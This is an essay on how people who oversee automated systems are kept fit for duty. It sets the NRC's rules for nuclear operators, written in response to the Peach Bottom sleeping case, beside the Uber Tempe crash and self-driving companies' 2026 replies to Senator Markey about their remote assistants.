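For decades, nuclear reactor operators have watched a process that mostly runs itself, often at night, and have had to notice when it goes wrong. Many overseers of AI systems are now starting to do similar work. The operators' job involves little AI, but the American rules on their rest, drinking and drug use are unusually complete. Those rules depend on a guarded site, colleagues in the same room and a regulator that can close the business, and most overseers of AI don't work under these conditions.

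### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, heard that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), a warning to the rest of the industry, for at least five months control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

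The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports testimony that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators once dozed at the same time. Stello (1988) told the NRC's commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that operators had also left the control room area unattended, read material unrelated to the job and played video games. One would expect people who are bored with monitoring to read and play games. This may even have kept some of the operators awake, but people absorbed in a game aren't watching the panels.

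The five months covered only what investigators had established in the first week. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) later called the inattention pervasive and listed earlier warnings. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied sleeping and claimed he had been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep, according to testimony filed with *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, a memo by the NRC lawyer Gutierrez (1987). The memo itself records a third-hand allegation that an operator had to wake an NRC inspector twice. In June 1986 the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, after three penalties in 1983 and 1984.

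The file with Gutierrez's memo also contains the NRC's lists of what went wrong at each level. Reactor operators tolerated their colleagues' behaviour. Shift supervisors and superintendents joined in, knowing that it broke the procedures, and none of these groups recognized it as unsafe. Plant managers discouraged staff from reporting problems to their superiors, failed to control overtime, and took no firm action when they learned of inattention. Above them, the Philadelphia Electric Company discouraged managers from holding anyone to account and discouraged its quality inspectors from criticizing management. Shift work there was a dead-end career, with too few staff and too much overtime.

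An operator who wanted to report a sleeping colleague would therefore have had to tell someone who sometimes slept too. Months of quiet nights may also have seemed to show that sleeping did no harm. People become complacent about reliable automation in much the same way.

In its first plan for reopening Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric Company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of replacement operators, and a culture rooted in coal- and oil-fired power stations. The NRC set the plan aside, partly because it did not address the company's failure to find the problem on its own. The company later conceded that its earlier reorganizations had not changed attitudes at the plant.

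The plant stayed shut for about two years, which cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The company replaced the entire chain of operations managers, hired more staff and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. It also introduced a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

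### Who the rule covers and which tests they take

The NRC's present rule, Part 26, dates from March 2008. Its text, with later amendments, appears as *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Plants must provide reasonable assurance that workers are not under the influence of any substance, legal or illegal, or impaired "from any cause" in a way that affects their work. The rule also aims for workers to be trustworthy, as shown by their avoidance of substance abuse.

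The programme covers everyone who may enter a reactor's protected area without an escort. Five groups must also stay within limits on their working hours: operators, certain radiation and chemistry staff, certain members of the fire brigade, maintenance workers on important equipment, and security staff. The people who run the testing must take tests themselves. NRC employees, including inspectors, are exempt from Part 26.

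Workers take drug and alcohol tests before they first gain access, when their behaviour or credible information points to substance abuse, after serious events to which their own error may have contributed, as follow-up to check that they are staying abstinent, and at random. eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing* requires a plant to carry out at least half as many random tests each year as it has people in the programme. Everyone must have an equal chance of selection, and collectors must come at unpredictable times, including weekends, holidays and late shifts. Anyone who has just taken a test goes straight back into the draw, so that workers tested early in the year cannot assume they won't be tested again that year.

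The laboratory must test for marijuana, cocaine, several opioids, amphetamines and phencyclidine (PCP). The minimum list excludes tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines. Plants may add other controlled drugs, and may test for a particular one if they suspect its use. But a drug taken on a valid prescription is not an illegal drug under the rule, so testing is a weak safeguard against sedation by ordinary medicine. The NRC relies instead on written policies, training and people's honesty.

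A positive drug result does not count until a physician, the medical review officer, has discussed it with the worker, but alcohol results need no such review. NRC's *Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol* sets the blood alcohol limit at 0.04%, half the American limit for driving, and lowers it to 0.03% after an hour at work and 0.02% after two hours. The limit presumably falls to allow for the alcohol that the body clears in the meantime.

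Workers also may not drink alcohol in the five hours before they arrive at work. Plants must tell them that five hours is the minimum and may not be enough. Heavy drinking in the evening can still impair people the next day.

When a plant calls someone in unexpectedly, it must ask whether they feel fit for duty and whether they have drunk alcohol in the past five hours. If they have, the plant must check their fitness, with a breath test or by other means, but may not punish them for the drinking. In an emergency, it may use even someone who might be impaired, under whatever controls it judges necessary. Companies that keep engineers on call to fix a failing AI system could copy this arrangement cheaply. Engineers would have less reason to lie about drinking if they knew they wouldn't be punished for admitting it.

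### Colleagues as observers

Everyone in the programme must learn to recognise impairment in others from drugs, alcohol, fatigue or any other cause, and must report concerns to a person named in the plant's policy. They must score at least 80% in an examination on this and related topics, and repeat the training or the examination about once a year. Plants must also offer confidential counselling, and may not require counsellors to routinely pass on the names of people who come voluntarily.

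Staff at Peach Bottom could recognise a sleeping colleague without training, but the plant lacked people willing to report him and managers willing to act. Part 26 makes reporting a duty and requires independent auditors to examine the whole programme at least about every two years. These measures would make a culture like Peach Bottom's harder to sustain. But a duty to report has little force where supervisors are sleeping too, and an audit of policies and records doesn't involve observing the control room at night.

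### Hours, rest and admitting to being tired

eCFR's *Work hours* limits work to 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. Workers must have ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing schedules, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. They must also have enough days off, averaged over a shift cycle of up to six weeks. Subtracting those days from seven and multiplying by the length of the shift gives the longest average week for each schedule.

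| Schedule | Days off per week | Longest average week |
|---|---|---|
| 8-hour shifts | 1 | 48 hours |
| 10-hour shifts | 2 | 50 hours |
| 12-hour shifts, operators | 2.5 | 54 hours |
| 12-hour shifts, maintenance | 2 | 60 hours |
| 12-hour shifts, security | 3 | 48 hours |

A plant may instead hold everyone to an average of 54 hours a week. For the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor is disconnected from the grid, operators working on the outage need only three days off in every 15. That allows twelve 12-hour shifts in 15 days, or about 67 hours a week.

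The limit of 16 hours in a day is loose by the standards of sleep-loss research. Someone who gets up 90 minutes before a 16-hour shift has been awake for 17.5 hours by the end of it. By some of the comparisons with alcohol described earlier, that is like working at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, a level at which the NRC would send a worker home for drinking. Even if those comparisons overstate the effects of sleep loss, the NRC is clearly stricter about alcohol than about tiredness.

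The numerical limits are the same by night as by day, although people are much sleepier before dawn. The limits apply to whole shifts and days, and the section on hours sets no maximum for continuous watching. A crew can therefore comply with it and still leave one person at a quiet panel long after that person's vigilance has begun to decline. Unscheduled work by telephone from home during a break doesn't count as work if it lasts no more than about half an hour, even in the middle of the night.

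Part 26 partly makes up for these gaps by requiring plants to assess people as well as count their hours. Under eCFR's *Fatigue assessments*, a worker may declare that they are too tired to work safely. The plant must then either give them at least ten hours' rest or have a trained assessor examine them. It must also arrange an assessment when a worker seems to be struggling to stay alert, and the person who noticed cannot carry it out. The assessor must consider sleep lost in the past day, sleep lost over a longer period, and the time of day. A plant cannot conclude that someone is fit just because their hours were within the limits.

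The NRC does not require the assessment to include a test of alertness, so the outcome depends largely on how the worker looks and what he or she says about recent sleep. A five-minute reaction test would give the assessor a measurement to compare with the worker's account.

A plant can also waive the limits on hours. According to eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, a senior manager or shift manager must first decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and consider at least the past 14 days of work. The plant must record its reasons. Once a year it must review everyone who received more than one waiver and check whether it employs enough people, which is useful because a plant that repeatedly needs waivers is probably understaffed.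 The limits don't apply during a declared emergency.

A plant that accuses a worker of breaking its fitness policy must tell the worker the grounds and give them a chance to respond. The person who reviews the case may be a manager but may not be involved in running the fitness programme. If the review finds in the worker's favour, the plant must correct its records.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

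The NRC made a small change in December 2025, when it set an expiry date of 8 January 2027, which it may still extend, for the clause on who may issue binding interpretations of Part 26. The larger change came on 30 March 2026, with a separate set of fitness rules for reactors licensed under Part 53, another section of the NRC's regulations. Companies building these reactors can follow either the new rules or most of the existing ones. As of July 2026, older plants must still follow the 50% testing rate and the limits on hours.

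The new rules account for plants with few staff and for people who operate equipment remotely. At older plants, coverage depends mainly on whether a person may enter the site or must report to its emergency centre. At Part 53 plants, the NRC also covers people who never enter the site but make decisions or give directions that affect its safety or security. The same principle applied to AI would cover approvers at home as fully as those in a control room, if their decisions could cause serious harm.

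Observation is harder when people work apart or alone. eCFR's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs for Facilities Licensed Under 10 CFR Part 53* (2026) allows observation by live video and sound where necessary. If operators are too busy to watch one another, the plant must install such a system for those who handle the reactor's controls. A trained person may assess a worker's fatigue remotely only if another trained person is in the room with the worker, which would not be the case for someone overseeing an AI system alone at home.

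Random testing is also a problem at small sites. At a site with five workers, testing half the workforce means two or three tests a year, and people might guess when the next one is due. A site too small for unpredictable draws must therefore have an outside administrator run the random draw, which can include workers from several companies. Only these sites may collect saliva samples over a video link.

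Part 53 plants may also screen people at the entrance with a non-invasive detector for drugs and alcohol. An alarm leads to a full test, and the plant may not punish anyone because of the alarm alone. If full tests leave 85% or more of a substance's alarms unconfirmed over a year, the plant must stop screening for that substance until it has improved the accuracy. A detector can therefore stay in use even if four out of five of its alarms are false. This may be tolerable at a gate with a testing room nearby, but it would be a considerable nuisance for an employer who had to send each person across town for the full test.

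The new rules are weaker on fatigue in one respect. The NRC offers Part 53 plants two programmes, and those that meet a criterion in its security rules can choose either. One includes the full requirements for managing fatigue. The other includes them only for companies licensed to manufacture reactors, although every plant's written procedures must still cover days off or average hours. A plant could therefore have a complete drug-testing programme but a less thorough one for fatigue, which was the more obvious problem at Peach Bottom.

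### What a random test can catch

At a yearly rate of 50%, each worker can expect half a test per year. If a worker has about 200 shifts a year and collectors spread their tests evenly over them, the chance of a test on any one shift is

0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

On average, a worker faces a random test on one shift in 400. Someone who comes to work drunk ten times a year has a chance of 1 − 0.9975¹⁰, or about 2.5%, of being tested on one of those shifts. The chance is about 12% for someone drunk on 50 shifts and about 39% for someone drunk on all 200. More than half of workers go a given year without a random test.

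Suppose that 800 people at the plant each work 200 shifts a year and that 1% of them are drunk on any given shift. Of their 160,000 shifts a year, they work 1,600 drunk. The plant carries out 400 random tests a year and can expect to catch four of these. To have an even chance of catching someone who is drunk on ten shifts a year, it would need to test everyone about 13 times a year, roughly 27 times as often as the NRC requires.

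These figures make testing look slightly more effective than it is. A worker who was over the limit on arrival may be under it by the time the collector comes. Part 26 requires some testing on late shifts but not the same share as on day shifts, so the chance of being tested at night could be lower than 0.25%. The same calculation would apply to the remote assistants of self-driving cars if their employer tested them at the same yearly rate.

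Random testing must therefore work mainly by deterrence. Workers may respond to how likely a test seems and how much they could lose. The chance of at least one test rises to about 92% over five years, which gives a person who wants a long career at the plant reason to take testing seriously. Deterrence is less likely to work on someone who is dependent on alcohol, underestimates how long it stays in the blood, or doesn't expect to keep the job long. It also can't reduce fatigue, because people can't decide to be less tired.

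### Past use and present impairment

The odds are different for cannabis because the NRC's drug test detects a marijuana metabolite, a substance the body makes as it breaks the drug down. A breath test measures alcohol that is in the body at the time, but the metabolite shows only that the person took cannabis at some point, not whether the drug is affecting them now.

Because traces of cannabis can linger for days or weeks, someone who smokes it on Saturday evening may test positive on Tuesday morning, long after the effects have worn off. Someone who smoked ten minutes before the test might get much the same result, or even pass if the metabolite had not yet built up. Measuring THC in the blood instead would not solve the problem, because it is also a poor guide to impairment.

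Random tests are therefore much more likely to catch off-duty cannabis users than drunk workers. Someone who smokes every weekend and stays above the cutoff all week will fail any test during the year, so the chance of detection is about 39%. That is roughly 16 times the chance for the person who arrives drunk ten times a year, although the smoker may never have worked while impaired.

Part 26 is less contradictory here than it looks, because the NRC wants nuclear workers to be trustworthy as well as alert. The agency defines a confirmed positive result as evidence that a person has used a drug in breach of the rules, and past use of an illegal drug is relevant to trustworthiness in itself. An employer who cares only whether an approver can think clearly now would learn little from the same result, and would lose some capable people by acting on it. A readiness test would suit that employer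 better. In some places, the law may rule out the drug test anyway.

### Whether the rules prevent accidents

It is hard to judge from plants' records whether these measures prevent accidents. If the share of positive random tests falls, fewer people may be using drugs, or more may have learned to avoid detection, switched to substances outside the standard list, or left for employers who don't test. Each plant must also count its fatigue assessments every year and note what prompted them. If few workers declare themselves too tired, most may be well rested, or some may be afraid of what their manager will think.

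The recovery of Peach Bottom is not much help either. The company changed its managers, staffing, training, promotion, shifts and chairs at about the same time, under close watch by the NRC, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The shutdown also did not settle how firmly the NRC would act in future. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* complains that the NRC treated sleeping nuclear workers far more gently in 2007 than in 1987, for no apparent reason. Inconsistent enforcement weakens both random testing, which relies on deterrence, and observation, which relies on people believing that a report will lead to action.

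A convincing study of random testing would compare accident rates at companies that began testing at different times, or that tested different shares of their workers each year, and control for everything else that changed. Transport suits such a study better than nuclear power because crashes are common enough to compare. Even a clear benefit among lorry drivers would apply only partly to people who approve payments or software changes, because they seldom have to react within a second.

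The case for limiting hours is stronger, because experiments show directly that performance falls as people stay awake. But a limit on hours helps only if people use the time off to sleep. The ten hours between shifts also have to cover travel, meals and family, and a worker with a newborn or a second job may return more tired than when they left. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, during which information can be lost.

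The details of a limit can matter too. Federal Register (2011) records a petition from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, claiming that the original requirement for days off was so complex and inflexible that it had reduced the rule's safety benefits. The NRC then added the 54-hour weekly average as an alternative. The industry had an obvious interest in more flexible schedules, and its claim is not a measurement of fatigue or accidents. Still, a rigid rule could plausibly force a plant to break up a schedule its crews had adapted to.

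Limiting the hours people spend overseeing AI would first require knowing what those hours are. A nuclear plant can count its operators' hours because they work scheduled shifts at one site for one employer. A programmer who approves a software agent's commands between meetings, and again at home at eleven at night, may have no record of having been on duty.

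## Self-driving cars, from safety drivers to remote assistants

Companies that build self-driving cars have used two kinds of overseer. During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Once the cars drive with no one at the wheel, remote assistants oversee them from desks. The evidence on the two is uneven. Federal investigators reconstructed one safety driver's last drive almost second by second, but most public information about remote assistants comes from their employers.

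### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The operator in the driver's seat had already completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself.

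The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to deal with a real emergency, but the car did not alert her during that second. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

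The operator therefore had to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The operator spent five of the last six seconds looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show for the whole drive. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

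The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

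### One operator where there had been two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators the change allowed it to run more cars. The operator in Tempe had started her training for the passenger-seat job and switched to working alone in October.

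The NTSB objected that a lone operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The car had also lost a second person who could watch the road and whose presence reminded the driver of the job. With a colleague in the car recording what it did, a driver could have streamed a show for 40 minutes only if that colleague said nothing. A colleague doesn't guarantee attention, though, since operators at Peach Bottom slept in front of one another.

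Uber allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours. It required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after no more than four and a half hours, and recommended one after two and a half. Operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake the whole time. The required break came long after vigilance usually starts to decline. The investigators did not measure how monotonous the work was, but repeating a familiar route in a car that usually drives itself without trouble resembles the simulated drives that made NASA's volunteers drowsy.

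A camera in each Uber car faced the driver, so supervisors could check whether operators were watching. They seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because supervisors checked so rarely, it is unknown how many other operators broke the ban. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award a few months earlier, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

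### Fit for duty but not watching

The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and ruled it out as a factor in the crash, although it happened late on a Sunday evening, during a dull task, on the operator's second night shift in a row. The NTSB pieced together her previous days from interviews, phone records and Uber's files. She had more than 12 hours available for sleep before her shift on 17 March, got home from it at 3:15 the next morning, and then had another seven hours available. She drove to Tucson, 109 miles away, to see her family, and was back in time to start work at 7:30 p.m. At the time of the crash she had been driving for about 45 minutes. However, the NTSB's records cannot show how long she actually slept.

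The timing of the phone use is also evidence against fatigue. She took the phone out and put it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so a long watch had not yet had time to tire her. She may have expected to be bored because she had already done 73 laps. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, which is plausible for someone who had seen the car manage the same streets so often.

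The evidence that she was sober is thinner. A police officer trained to recognise drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test, so nobody took a sample of her blood, though a laboratory did test the pedestrian's. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but no one asked her to take one, even though her supervisor arrived almost at once. The policy also required tests at hiring and at random, and she had never taken either. The NTSB concluded that impairment played no part, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise, but that conclusion rests on one officer's observation.

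Even if Uber had used every standard measure of fitness for duty that evening, a sober, rested operator would have passed the drug test and the readiness test, stayed within the limit on hours, truthfully declared that she was fit, and then started the show. Employers can use these measures to check whether operators are able to watch the road, but they have to observe them to find out whether they are doing so. Uber could have done this by reviewing the recordings it had.

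### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car again. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two.

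Before the crash, Uber's only communication with operators about fatigue was a memo reminding supervisors that operators who felt tired could go home without being disciplined. After the crash, Uber replaced the memo with a full fatigue policy and training, and began the drug tests it had promised but not carried out.

The camera and the second operator address the cause the NTSB identified. The drug tests and the fatigue policy were sensible for this job, but the NTSB had ruled out both problems in this crash. The changes to the car might have mattered more than any of these. Uber had previously switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, but now left it on. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a car with newer software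 braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. These are the companies' own simulations, and their engineers already knew the details of the crash, but the results suggest that better automation could have saved the pedestrian whether or not the operator looked up.

### Seven companies answer a senator

By early 2026, several companies were carrying passengers or freight with no one at the wheel. On 3 February, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven of them about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Markey (2026) pointed out that manufacturers promote self-driving cars as a cure for drunk driving but give no assurance that their own remote staff are sober. He asked how the companies screened applicants for past drunk driving, prevented intoxication at work, and managed fatigue and distraction, and how long shifts were.

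The replies came between 17 February and 26 March. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Markey's office published the other six letters in the same file. In the table, "not stated" means that the letter does not mention a measure, though the company may still use it.

| Company | Test at hiring | Random tests | Tests on suspicion | Shift length | Breaks | Reporting fatigue |
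|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Drugs and alcohol | Not stated | Yes | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and others, away from the desk | Reporting process and time off, no retaliation |
| May Mobility | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 8¼ hours including lunch, daytime | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Immediate removal from duty, no discipline |
| Motional | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, where appropriate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
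| Nuro | Not stated separately | "Regular" drug tests, kind not stated | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated | Fatigue programme, no details |
| Tesla | Drugs | Yes, rate not stated | Yes | About 7.5 hours in the seat | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | May stop work on reporting symptoms |
| Waymo | Drugs and alcohol | 45% of agents every three months, drugs and alcohol | Yes | About 9 hours, including nights | As needed, by logging out | May log out when tired |
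| Zoox | Drugs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Regular", plus lunch | Not stated |

Only Waymo gives a rate for its random tests. An agent there can expect 1.8 tests a year, more than three times the minimum for nuclear plants. Each quarterly draw leaves out 55% of agents, so if the draws are independent, about 9% of agents (0.55⁴) go a whole year without a test. An agent who works 200 shifts a year would still be tested, on average, on fewer than one shift in 100.

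May Mobility, which runs small shuttle services, takes almost the opposite approach. The company mentions no drug or alcohol tests in its letter. Before every shift, its assistants fill in a questionnaire about whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager then judges whether they can work that day. Self-assessment is unreliable, and a drunk employee may lie. The manager's assessment is a better safeguard, and it is feasible because the company has only a few assistants, all in one building in Michigan. Waymo has agents in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, where it supervises them through contractors, so it has a greater need for tests that don't depend on a manager knowing the agents well enough to notice something odd.

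Nuro says it modelled its drug testing on the rules of the US Department of Transportation. Uber's policy followed the same model before the Tempe crash, but Uber had never tested the operator. A written policy is therefore weak evidence of what a company does, though Uber's case is not evidence that Nuro neglects its own policy. Most of the letters came from lawyers or government-relations staff, and none gives the number of positive tests, fatigue reports or people sent home. Waymo had an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD in 2025. Waymo's description of the audit covers training, daily operations and whether the work counts as remote assistance, but does not mention drug tests or fatigue.

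### Nights, breaks and the freedom to stop

Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest in the letters. Its assistants work four days one week and three the next, an average of 42 hours a week. Nuclear operators on 12-hour shifts are allowed to average 54. Aurora's schedule gives assistants generous weekly rest, so the main risk is fatigue at the end of a night shift. An assistant who gets up four hours before a 12-hour night shift has been awake for 16 hours when it ends, during or soon after the hours when people are sleepiest.

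May Mobility avoids this problem by operating its assistance desk only from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., which a service that runs all night can't do. One typical Waymo shift runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., which includes most of the body clock's low point. Waymo's overseas sites could help, since 3 a.m. in Phoenix is 6 p.m. in Manila. Waymo's letter doesn't say which sites cover which hours, and it justifies the overseas sites by the need for round-the-clock service and for backup if a centre fails. Markey objects to the overseas agents over security, delay and licensing. But if Waymo uses them to cover American nights, moving all the work to the United States would put more people on night shifts.

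The companies also differ in how easily a tired person can stop. A Waymo agent can log out, and the system immediately sends requests to other agents instead. Waymo's letter doesn't mention any need to ask first. Tesla's assistants don't have to continue if they report symptoms of fatigue, but they need a team leader's approval for extra breaks. Tesla also writes that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from remote duties and possibly dismissal. An assistant who has been fighting sleep for an hour could reasonably wonder whether admitting it would count as reporting fatigue or as fatigued driving. Aurora and May Mobility promise not to penalize anyone for reporting fatigue.

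Even Waymo's agents may be less free to log out than they seem. Waymo judges them partly on how quickly they handle requests, and it doesn't say in its letter whether managers also count the time agents spend logged out. If they do, tired agents have a reason to stay connected.

Several companies also restrict distractions. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floors, May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Aurora limits idle conversation. These rules would have made it harder to do what the operator did in Tempe, but they also remove things that might keep someone awake between requests. Short breaks away from the desk are a safer way to relieve boredom than allowing phones at the desk.

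### The argument for advice on request

In his letter, Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who work in a regulated profession. Waymo rejected the comparison in its reply because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole journey, while Waymo's agents don't watch any particular car. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent certified for that type of request. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for another car. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. It often resolves the question before the agent answers, and it can reject the advice if it calculates that following it would be unsafe.

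Other companies make much the same argument. Interiano adds that Aurora's trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox writes that its cars would not follow dangerous guidance based on an out-of-date picture.

This is a good argument as far as vigilance is concerned. The operator in Tempe had a few seconds, at about 44 mph, to notice a danger that nothing had alerted her to. A remote assistant receives an alert and a specific question, often from a car that has stopped or can stop. If drowsiness slows the assistant, the usual result is a delay. The job largely removes the search for rare signals, the task that long watching and lost sleep most reliably impair. A tired assistant can also easily hand over to someone else mid-shift without stopping a car.

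How alert assistants need to be, and are likely to stay, depends on how often requests arrive. All seven companies kept that figure from the public. Waymo reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. No agent has a fixed set of cars, and most cars need no help at a given moment, so the ratio of about 43 cars per agent is misleading, though Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as overseeing those cars.

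A rough estimate of agents' workload from Waymo's other figures is more useful. The company provides about 400,000 trips a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 trips for each hour of an agent's time. If one trip in ten led to a request that an agent had to answer, each agent would get one about every 18 minutes and would spend most of the night waiting, which risks boredom and drowsiness. If every trip led to two requests, each agent would get one about every 53 seconds, which risks overload and hurried answers. These workloads would need different breaks and staffing, and the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

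The work also changes as the software improves. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. These shares don't show whether the number of requests fell, but they suggest that repetitive requests are giving way to a more varied mix. That could make the job more interesting, but also harder for someone short of sleep, who may adapt poorly to the unexpected.

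Some remote assistants do much more than give brief advice. After a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan phoned emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Waymo has a senior team in the United States that handles collisions, speaks to police and riders, and arranges towing. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. A car's ability to refuse advice does not protect against a late or muddled emergency call, and ordinary standards of alertness seem appropriate for someone driving a car, even slowly.

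### A wrong answer about a school bus

By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was displaying its stop signals, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo attributed such incidents partly to a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

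NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car with nobody in it passed another school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, this time after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

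The car detected its own uncertainty, stopped and requested help, as the companies say their cars do. The safeguard that failed was its supposed ability to reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data and refuse to drive into a cyclist, but it is much less able to check the answer to a factual question. If this car's software could have reliably established that the signals were active, it would have had little need for help. The companies' assurance is therefore stronger for advice about where to drive than for advice about what something is.

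Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the agent was tired, drunk or distracted, and the NTSB has not explained the mistake. The agent may simply have had a poor view of the signals. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which could have made it look as though the signals were off. The question also combined two others, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the agent would have answered "no" if either seemed untrue. And because Waymo measures how quickly agents handle requests, an agent might rush a difficult image.

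The case still shows why remote assistants need to be alert when they give brief advice on request. The agent had to look at a picture carefully enough to answer one question correctly, and a wrong answer made a stopped car move. This is much more like an approver's work than a safety driver's, because the agent did not have to detect a rare event or react within a second. A tired person might cope with it better than with an hour of watching, but nobody appears to have tested remote assistants on this task after a short night's sleep or at the end of a night shift.

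Most of the earlier violations show a different limit of advice on request. A car requests help only when its software detects uncertainty, and software that wrongly decides to drive on may detect none. The test car in Tempe kept misclassifying the woman until it was too late, so remote advice could have helped her only if the car had requested it in time. A safety driver who is watching can catch a mistake that the software missed, but a remote assistant who waits for requests can't, however rested and sober. In Austin, the violations were reported by employees of the school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Companies that replace watching with advice on request require less vigilance from their staff but leave some errors for outsiders to find.

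### The senator's findings and later developments

Markey's staff turned the replies into a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, with five main findings. All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo is the only company that uses assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lack an American driving licence. Delays in the connection between car and assistant vary by company. The school-bus incident casts doubt on the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice.

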